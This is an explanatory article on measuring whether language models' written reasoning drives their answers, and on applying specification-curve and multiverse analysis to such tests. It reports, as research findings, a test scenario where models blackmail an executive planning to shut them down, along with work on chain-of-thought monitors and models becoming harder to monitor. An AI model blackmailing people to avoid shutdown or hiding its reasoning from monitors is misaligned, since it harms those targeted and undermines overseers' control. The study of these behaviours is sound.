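# Using specification curves and sensitivity analysis to test whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answers

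## What it means for stated reasoning to drive an answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, calculates 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, adds 5 + 12 + 13, and answers 30 cm.

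Models tend to do better on problems with several steps when they write the steps out. This is partly because a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with a fixed depth of computation for each. Once an intermediate result is written down, later tokens can draw on it, so a long problem becomes a series of short ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for studying written reasoning partly on this point. The paper adds that a correct final answer reveals little about how the model reached it, since recall or a shortcut can produce the same answer.

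A reader can't tell from the steps about the triangle whether the model used them to get 30. Triangles with sides 5, 12 and 13 are common in textbooks, so the model could have had the answer before it wrote the steps.

Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. The usual reference, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

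Two of their recommendations influenced later work. The first is that people should not rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The second is that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read loses information, so a determined critic can always find some input where it fails. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) still quotes the definition in a prompt to models, along with two ways of falling short of it, which are writing something that is not the real reasoning and leaving out something that mattered.

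### Three claims that sound alike

"The reasoning drives the answer" can mean at least three things.

Driving an answer can mean causal dependence, where the answer changes when someone changes the written reasoning in a way that should matter. Researchers can test this with an edit, which is any deliberate change to the written reasoning, such as cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with filler. In the triangle example, a researcher could change 13 to 14 and see whether the answer becomes 31.

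Saying that stated reasoning drives an answer can mean that the text discloses what influenced the answer. In the standard test, hint acknowledgement, a researcher adds a hint to each prompt, keeps the questions where the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Or it can mean that the text correctly describes the computation inside the network. This is the closest of the three to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and the hardest to check. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*,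 Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this claim more systematically. They look for internal concepts that are active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then remove those concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

A model's answer can depend on something its stated reasoning doesn't acknowledge. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The options are (A) 16:05, (B) 16:15 and (C) 16:25, and the model correctly picks B. The researcher then adds "My colleague thinks it's C" to the prompt, and the model switches to C.

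Suppose the model writes, "95 minutes is 1 hour 45. 14:40 plus 1 hour 45 is 16:25, so C," without mentioning the colleague. When the researcher corrects "1 hour 45" to "1 hour 35" and has the model continue from there, it answers B, with the hint still in the prompt. The hint changed the answer by changing the arithmetic, so the answer causally depends on the text even though the text fails hint acknowledgement.

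Suppose a different model writes: "The colleague suggests C, and I give that some weight. 95 minutes is 1 hour 45, so C." The researcher makes the same correction, and the model still answers C. It also answers C when she deletes the reasoning. This model acknowledges the hint, but its answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, because it takes C straight from the prompt. Neither experiment shows how either model adds times internally.

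Something like the first train model turns up in practice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for three fairly small open models. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the chains that ended in a switch to the hinted answer failed to mention the hint. Many researchers would call all of those chains unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava went on to measure how much of the hint's influence passed through the text. Write $x$ for the plain question and $c$ for the chain the model produced for it, $x_h$ and $c_h$ for the versions with the hint, and $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two routes are

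$$\text{through the text: } p(x, c_h) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{direct: } p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

The first expression measures the effect through the text by leaving the hint out of the question and changing only the chain. Suppose the model in the train example gives C a probability of 0.05 with the plain question and plain chain. The probability rises to 0.70 if only the chain is replaced with the one containing the faulty arithmetic, and to 0.10 if only the hint is added to the question. The effect through the text is then 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the direct effect is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

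When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the effect through the text was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three datasets, though it was not always the larger effect. The chains of thought did not mention the professor. For one bigger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the effect through the text was negative when the hint was in the question's metadata, so the text written under that hint made the hinted answer less likely. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that accumulates from sentence to sentence without the text mentioning the hint.

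The 80% figure is uncertain because Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint, and that judge had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. They ran two other faithfulness tests on the chains that had failed for not mentioning the hint, and for some models more than half of those chains passed. This result held when they kept only chains with no hint words, so it is more reliable than the 80% figure.

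Researchers disagree about how these claims bear on faithfulness. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful chain must meet several conditions, including causal dependence and completeness (disclosing every critical cause). Zaman and Srivastava respond that a computation spread over a whole network cannot fit into a readable paragraph without loss, so an omission shows that the reasoning is incomplete but not necessarily anything worse. *CASE* (2026) sets a different and stricter rule, that the prompt may influence the answer only through the written reasoning. Under that rule, the first train model could count as faithful even though its reader never learns about the colleague.

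Requiring the answer to depend on the stated reasoning may also be too strict. A model that writes "I remember this triangle, the answer is 30" could be accurately reporting how it got the answer, even if it would still answer 30 with that sentence deleted. The chain would then fail a test of causal dependence but seem to satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

Measurements of acknowledgement and dependence disagreed in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026). On questions where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. One of the paper's measures of dependence, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the chain, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased. That may be right, but they also argue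 that a chain can be necessary for the answer while omitting something from the prompt that mattered. If so, acknowledgement and dependence need not rank two models alike, and a disagreement between them is weak evidence against either measure.

### Who relies on the text

Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought, mostly from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by how much they relied on the reasoning being a true account. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

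People who oversee AI systems rely on stated reasoning too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can read chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this kind of monitoring is imperfect and may be fragile. By December 2026, it was common for one language model to review another's actions, its chain of thought or both, and to block harmful actions before they took effect, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

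These readers need different things from the text. A doctor checking a diagnosis wants to know what influenced it, so an undisclosed cause is a serious failure. A monitor needs less, since one visible sign of bad intent is enough to raise an alarm. Causal dependence matters to the monitor because a model that has to work through a complicated plan in writing cannot easily leave the plan out.

That protection weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve this ability, and the company expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. A measurement of how much last year's model depended on its written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to this year's model, and researchers will have to keep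 repeating the tests.

### One number, many possible tests

To test causal dependence, a researcher edits the stated reasoning and counts how often the answer changes. She first has to decide where to cut the reasoning, such as after its first sentence or halfway through, and whether to leave a gap, fill it with dots, or write in a wrong step. She also has to choose the wording that asks the model for its final answer and decide whether declining to choose an option counts as a changed answer. Each decision has more than one sensible option. Three kinds of edit, three places to make them, two answer prompts, two sampling settings and two scoring rules already give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 versions of the test on a single set of questions.

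Each of the 72 is a specification, one complete combination of choices that turns a question into a number. The researcher's freedom to pick among them is called researcher degrees of freedom, a term most common in psychology. It covers both arbitrary choices made in good faith and choices made because they gave a striking result. A reader who sees one number cannot tell which kind of choice produced it, or whether the other 71 specifications would give a similar result.

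Published estimates of how often a single model acknowledges hints vary widely. Barez and colleagues cite two studies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, which acknowledged hints about 39% of the time in one and 59% in the other. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a third study, by Cornish and Rogers, in which the same model was given 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Different questions and hints could account for all of this variation, without a mistake in any of the studies.

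Measured dependence on reasoning can also change with the prompt. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much DeepSeek-V3.2's answers depended on individual reasoning steps, using 100 examples from a standard sentiment task. The dependence score was 11.9% with the original prompt and 20.6% with a prompt that told the model to go through the key indicators of sentiment one by one. But accuracy fell from 95% to 76%, so the new prompt changed the reasoning as well as the measurement.

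Whether that gap counts against the test depends on the estimand, the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. If she wants to know how much the model depends on its reasoning under the original prompt, she can ignore the 20.6%. If she wants to know how much it does so across the prompts people might reasonably use, she needs both figures, and reporting only one would mislead.

The same goes for the choice of edit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 by cutting it, from whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. In the triangle example, the model may still answer 30 from memory when the steps are deleted, but may follow the text and answer 31 when 13 is changed to 14. A researcher who made the first edit would find no dependence on the reasoning, while one who made the second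 would find plenty. Both would have measured correctly, but their estimands differ, so an average of their results would describe neither.

When a test can be specified in many defensible ways, applied statisticians can run all of them and study the whole set of results. A verdict that holds in 70 of 72 versions seems to deserve more confidence than one from a single version, unless the versions share a flaw. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting or rewording steps can leave a text the model would never have produced. Its answer may then change because the text is strange, whether or not the edited step mattered. If all 72 versions edit the text in this way, they could agree and all be wrong.

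## Existing tests that cut, edit or replace the reasoning

Most of the edits researchers now make to chains of thought are variations on four from the 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham, Chen and colleagues designed each edit to rule out a particular way stated reasoning can be unfaithful, and did not expect any one of them to establish on its own whether the reasoning is faithful.

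### Four edits from 2023

All four tests use the same model, questions and chains of thought. The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. They then asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They counted each sentence as one step, and the chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

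The truncation test cuts the chain after each sentence and asks the model to answer immediately. With a four-sentence chain, the model answers after zero, one, two, three and four sentences, and the researchers count how often each answer matches the one after the full chain. If the answers already match after zero sentences, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning it was written after the conclusion was settled.

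In Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from that sentence and then answers. In one question, 30% of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures, got 7.2% and chose the matching option. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67% instead. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have worked as intended.

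The paraphrase test checks whether the wording of the reasoning carries hidden information, such as a choice of synonym that means something to the model but that a human reader would miss. Another model, which isn't shown the question, rewords the first few sentences of the reasoning, and the original model continues from the reworded text. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not come from its exact wording.

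The filler test replaces the whole chain with rows of dots to check whether the extra computation each token allows improves accuracy even when the tokens carry no content. Accuracy never rose, and it fell slightly on two tasks, perhaps because the model had seen nothing like long rows of dots in training. The result rules out extra computation alone as the explanation for that model's gains from reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model could never learn to use filler tokens for computation.

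The truncation and mistake tests count changed answers, while the paraphrase and filler tests compare accuracy. Accuracy can stay at 70% while many answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The paraphrase result therefore doesn't show that individual answers stay the same when the reasoning is reworded.

In the mistake test, the model writes a new continuation after the edit, and a new continuation sometimes ends in a different answer even when nobody has inserted a mistake. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a control edit that should not affect the answer. If 20% of answers change after a mistake and 12% change after a harmless paraphrase, the mistake accounts for only about 8 percentage points. The paraphrase test would make a good control if researchers scored it by how often answers change.

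### The area over the curve

The truncation test produces a whole curve for each task, which Lanham and colleagues reduce to a single number, the area over the curve (AOC). Let $s(f)$ be the share of chains for which the model gives its full-chain answer after seeing a fraction $f$ of the reasoning. Then

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - s(f)\bigr)\,df$$

Higher values mean the answer depended more on the reasoning. Chains of different lengths have different cutting points, so the researchers compute an AOC for each length and average them, weighting each by the share of chains of that length.

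Take an invented task where chains have four sentences, and suppose the answers match the full-chain answer 50%, 60%, 80%, 100% and 100% of the time after zero to four sentences. The shares that differ are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives

$$0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0) \approx 0.21$$

If four-sentence chains, with an AOC of 0.21, make up 60% of the sample, and five-sentence chains, with an AOC of 0.30, make up the other 40%, the task's AOC is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25. This result depends on how the researcher chooses to calculate each AOC, since simply averaging the four truncated points of the first curve would give 0.275 instead of 0.21.

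The AOC also combines how often the answer changes with how late it settles. Suppose two models each change half their answers when they get no reasoning at all. If the first model's answers always settle after the first of four sentences, its AOC is about 0.06. If the second model's answers settle only at the last sentence, its AOC is about 0.44, seven times as high, even though both models need their reasoning equally often.

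For the mistake test, the horizontal axis is the share of the chain that comes before the mistake. The results for both tests were:

| Task | Truncation AOC | Mistake AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles from civil service exams) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
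| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The two tests rank the tasks in almost the same order. The mistake AOC is higher on every task, by 0.05 to 0.11. A wrong sentence may mislead the model even when a missing one does no harm, or the new continuations may add noise. Without a control edit, we can't distinguish between these explanations from the table.

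Reasoning can change many of a model's answers without improving accuracy overall, so dependence on reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning is useful. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest AOC. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by almost five points, and the AOC was still higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped.

The paper's most discussed result concerns model size. To save computation, Lanham and colleagues tested other models only by comparing each one's answers with no reasoning and with all of it. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six tasks, it also changed its answer more often than smaller models did, probably because those were too weak to benefit from reasoning. Similarly, on addition problems, models depended less on their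 reasoning as they grew larger and as the sums got easier. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful explanations may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

### Stopping long chains early

Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering. These models produce chains of hundreds of sentences, so researchers can now see much more precisely when an answer stops changing.

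In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they report that the answer ever changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. A simple detector that reads the model's internal state could stop the reasoning early, saving 500 tokens per query with a 2% drop in accuracy.

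The 32% average covers very different tasks. Qwen3-4B kept the same answer throughout on 98% of questions about which software tool to use, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of questions with a numerical answer. A medium-effort version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B kept the same answer on only 8% of the numerical questions.

The average also depends on how one counts. Answers often flipped for a sentence or two and then flipped back, so Datta and colleagues also report smoothed results, which ignore a change unless it lasts for several sentences. From their table for Qwen3-4B, I get four averages depending on whether one smooths the answers and whether one weights the four tasks equally or by their number of examples:

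| | Tasks weighted equally | Tasks weighted by number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 43% | 37% |
| Smoothed | 37% | 31% |

All four are defensible estimates of how often the model's answer changes while it reasons. The highest is more than a third larger than the lowest, even though calculating them required no new experiments.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cuts the reasoning in the same way but measures the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. Confidence usually jumped once instead of climbing steadily. On one set of competition maths problems, the biggest jump in a GPT-OSS-20B chain was typically 4.6 times the next biggest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the biggest jump the commitment boundary. Its position varied more with the model than with the task. Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning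 tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

These figures are compatible with those of Datta and colleagues because the two studies kept different chains. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model was right without reasoning, or where reasoning added little confidence. That filter would exclude many of the queries in which Datta and colleagues saw no change. The commitment boundary therefore describes where reasoning matters in the cases where it does, but doesn't measure how common those cases are.

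Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers on either side of the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for problems from a 2025 maths competition, changing each by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the chain, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part unchanged, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

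The researchers call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. I think that word should be used carefully. Deleting the later text left the answer unchanged, but corrupting half the numbers in it changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the text could still affect the answer. The comparison between early and late errors is also uneven, because only the chains with late errors still contained a correct derivation that the model could use.

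Truncation can show that the model had enough to reach its answer by a certain point, but the later text may still have had a purpose, since a model might use it to check an answer it would otherwise have abandoned. The prompt that forces an answer also pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge.

### Resampling a sentence

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can miss the importance of a sentence that affects the answer through later steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model works out how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to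 binary, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer right after that sentence misses its importance because the model hasn't done any of the conversion yet.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 from just before it, where the model could write something else. Among the second group they kept only continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, according to a program that scores similarity. They then compared the final answers:

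$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer without } S)\,\|\,p(\text{answer with } S)\,\bigr]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the model answers 19 in 30% of continuations without the sentence and in 80% with it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance of the sentence is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

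Calculations looked most important in the forced-answer test, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work looked most important in the resampling test. One would expect this if plans determine which calculations the model goes on to do. But the evidence comes from only 20 chains, a right and a wrong one for each of 10 maths problems, and the researchers picked problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

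Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that the divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. It would also be 0.58 if the sentence had lowered the share of 19s from 70% to 20%. They instead measure how much each step changes the probability of the model's eventual answer, estimated from 50 continuations per step. By this measure, few steps matter. For a small model with its extended reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps in one set of maths problems clearly changed the probability by at least 10 points.

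Neither version of resampling identifies every step that a solution needs. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets the right answer from any point in its chain. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically necessary, but removing it changes nothing because the model works it out again, so their measure gives the step a score of zero. That score correctly reflects how much the step changed the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the answer needs the calculation to appear somewhere. Filtering for different meanings is of limited help when a model almost always writes the same step, because very few alternatives are left to compare.

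### Inserting errors at different levels of difficulty

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* updates the mistake test with a wider range of errors. The researchers took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school maths problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it followed errors more often on the benchmarks where it was less accurate.

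The type of error differed as well, since only the school maths problems had wrong numbers inserted. To separate the two explanations, the researchers tried the missing combinations:

| Type of error | School maths | Multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the regression explained, and the type of error accounted for 0.8%.

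That 0.8% is easy to misread because effects in opposite directions partly cancel when pooled. On the hard arithmetic, switching from words to numbers more than tripled the rate of wrong answers. On two other tasks, involving logic and counting, wrong numbers did slightly less damage than misleading words. A choice can therefore have a tiny average effect and still change the result a great deal on a particular task.

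The gradient may also be less steep than it looks. When people checked a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they found that the error had led to a wrong answer in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for school maths. The order is the same, but the gap between the two harder sets is smaller.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared removing the reasoning with substituting wrong reasoning, using five small models and four sets of two-option questions. When the reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When it was replaced with reasoning that argued for the wrong option, more than half of every model's answers flipped on one task, spotting anachronisms. Reasoning raised accuracy on that task by only about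 one percentage point, averaged over the five models.

On most tasks, Cox and colleagues could also predict the final answer well from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. This supports the deletion test's finding that the models often had an answer in advance, though a bad argument could still change that answer.

### Text the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* tests the objection from Barez and colleagues that an edited chain may be one the model would never have produced. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models decide to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

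Handwritten sentences and sentences from other reasoning chains had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

An unnatural edit can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is, if the model ignores the odd sentence. Barez and colleagues worried mainly about the opposite bias, where the answer changes because the text is strange. Both seem possible. However, a sentence the model writes for a particular point in its plan is probably more specific than a handwritten one, so the larger effects of model-written sentences may come partly from better arguments.

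One way to address the objection is to edit less. Truncation keeps only the model's own words, although the request for an immediate answer is still artificial. Resampling adds no text from outside the model, but it can only test sentences the model is reasonably likely to write.

Another reply, from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, is that models in practice often receive text they didn't write, including search results, the output of other programs and instructions from attackers. Planting a false statement is therefore the right way to test whether one will mislead a model. I find this convincing for that question, but it doesn't justify using the edit to test how a model uses its own reasoning.

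### Models that repair mistakes

If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it. In the triangle example from the previous section, a model given 14 instead of 13 might write "wait, the square root of 169 is 13" and still answer 30. The mistake test would score this as no dependence, even though the model used the text closely enough to correct it.

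*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tries to separate these cases by having a language model label each continuation as ignoring the error, correcting it or following it. The first two labels were unreliable. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the labelling model's instructions. The share that followed the error did not depend on those instructions, so it is the safer figure. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 17% or less on all three sets of questions. Such a low share could mean that the model depends little on its written reasoning or that it is good at checking that reasoning.

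A researcher can keep a model from correcting an inserted error in writing by asking for the answer immediately after the error, as Scalena and colleagues did with altered numbers. The model may still correct the error internally, and the result describes how it answers under an unusual constraint, when it cannot continue its written reasoning.

*Thought Branches* addresses the related problem that models often restate an idea after someone removes it. The researchers removed the idea each time it came back, counted the attempts this took, and measured the effect only in chains where it never returned. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the decision. Plans took more attempts to remove and affected the decision more. Removing each sentence only once had made all types of sentence look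 about equally important.

### Models that can answer unaided

A model that answers a question correctly both with and without reasoning gives the same answer each time, so it looks unfaithful on any test that counts changed answers. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions without reasoning and a share $b$ with it, the two answers must match on at least a share $a + b - 1$ of the questions. In the table from Lanham and colleagues, both accuracies on ARC Easy were 96%, so the answers matched on at least 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92 of the questions. Reasoning could have changed at most 8% of the answers, however the model used it. On AQuA, the accuracies were 28% and 43%, which sum to less than 100%, so there is no such limit.

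This problem could affect the result on model size, because larger models know more answers. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other families of models. Under some conditions, dependence on the reasoning again fell once models became capable enough, but the turning point was not at 13 billion parameters.

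They also noticed that weak models often favour a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful for a reason that has nothing to do with reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, counted how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without reasoning}}{\text{share that keep the same letter after shuffling}}$$

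Consider two imaginary models answering questions with four options. One always picks A, with or without reasoning and before or after shuffling, so both shares are 1 and its score is 1. The other is always right, so its answers are also the same with and without reasoning. But after shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so this model's score is 1/0.25 = 4. Before the correction, the two models looked equally unfaithful.

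After the correction, the score closely tracked accuracy. The $R^2$, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may simply be measuring accuracy. I think their underlying point is right but the 0.74 exaggerates it. The correction itself gives more accurate models higher scores, as the imaginary models show, so part of the correlation comes from the formula.

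One response is to use questions that are hard for the model. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems their model solved only sometimes, and Scalena and colleagues excluded those it got right without reasoning. This makes the test more sensitive, but the result applies only to hard questions. It also complicates comparisons between models, because questions that are hard for one may be easy for another. Comparing models of similar accuracy would help.

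The low scores may also correctly measure how much the answers causally depend on the reasoning. Even then, it would be a mistake to conclude that the reasoning is unfaithful, because post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues note.

### Choices the studies left fixed

Some of these studies did vary their own methods. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tried seven kinds of error, three positions and several sizes of numerical error, and Scalena and colleagues checked that their conclusions held at other confidence thresholds. But the main results of every study rest on choices that its authors set once:

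| Study | Choices fixed in the main results |
|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | One model for the four edits, one wording of the final question, temperature 0.8, one sentence per step, one model to write the mistakes |
| Bentham and colleagues | The same temperature as Lanham and colleagues, one answer prompt, reasoning removed completely or not at all |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Temperature 0.6, 100 continuations, one similarity cut-off for a different meaning, one prompt for forced answers |
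| *Thought Branches* | Temperature 0.7, one similarity measure, specific scenario prompts |
| Datta and colleagues | One answer prompt per task, temperature 0.6, one sentence per step, one similarity cut-off for search queries |
| Scalena and colleagues | The likeliest answer only, one answer prompt per task, one sentence per step, numbers altered by at most 5 |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | One corrupted step per chain, only questions first answered correctly, answers read only after a new continuation |
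| Cox and colleagues | Two-option questions, 50 per combination of model and task, temperature 0.7, one filler text |
| Du and colleagues | 50 continuations per step, steps divided at blank lines, 10 points as the smallest change that counts |

Studies word the request for an answer differently. Lanham and colleagues asked for "the single, most likely answer", while Bentham and colleagues had the model complete "So the right answer is (". Both wordings are reasonable, but the studies also used different models, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the wording.

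One reason for fixing so many of the test's settings is the amount of computation needed to vary them. The average chain in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence takes about 14,400 continuations per chain. Running 72 versions of the test on a single chain from one model would take more than a million.

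## How statisticians run specification curves and multiverse analyses

Running every version of a test takes much less work in psychology, where these methods are common, because researchers usually already have their data and change only the analysis.

### One questionnaire, 120 analyses

Multiverse analysis got its name from a 2016 reanalysis of two psychology studies. In those studies, published in 2013, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that single women were less religious when they were most fertile than at other points in their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. In the first study, of 275 women, the p-value for this pattern was .012, below the conventional significance threshold of .05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

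To get that number, the researchers first had to turn questionnaire answers into categories. They counted days 7 to 14 of the cycle as high fertility and days 17 to 25 as low. Other papers, including some by Durante, drew the lines elsewhere. One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The 2016 reanalysis covered five such choices:

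| Choice | Options in the first study |
|---|---|
| Which days count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to measure cycle length | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

These options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but some are inconsistent. A researcher can calculate a woman's cycle length from the dates of her last two periods or use her own estimate of her typical cycle. It makes little sense to exclude women by one measure and then use the other to predict their next period. This mismatch can happen in two ways, each of which occurs in 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, so removing these 60 leaves 120.

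Only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result, close to the 6 (5% of 120) expected on average from chance alone. The original p = .012 was correct, but it came from one of the few combinations where the pattern looked convincing.

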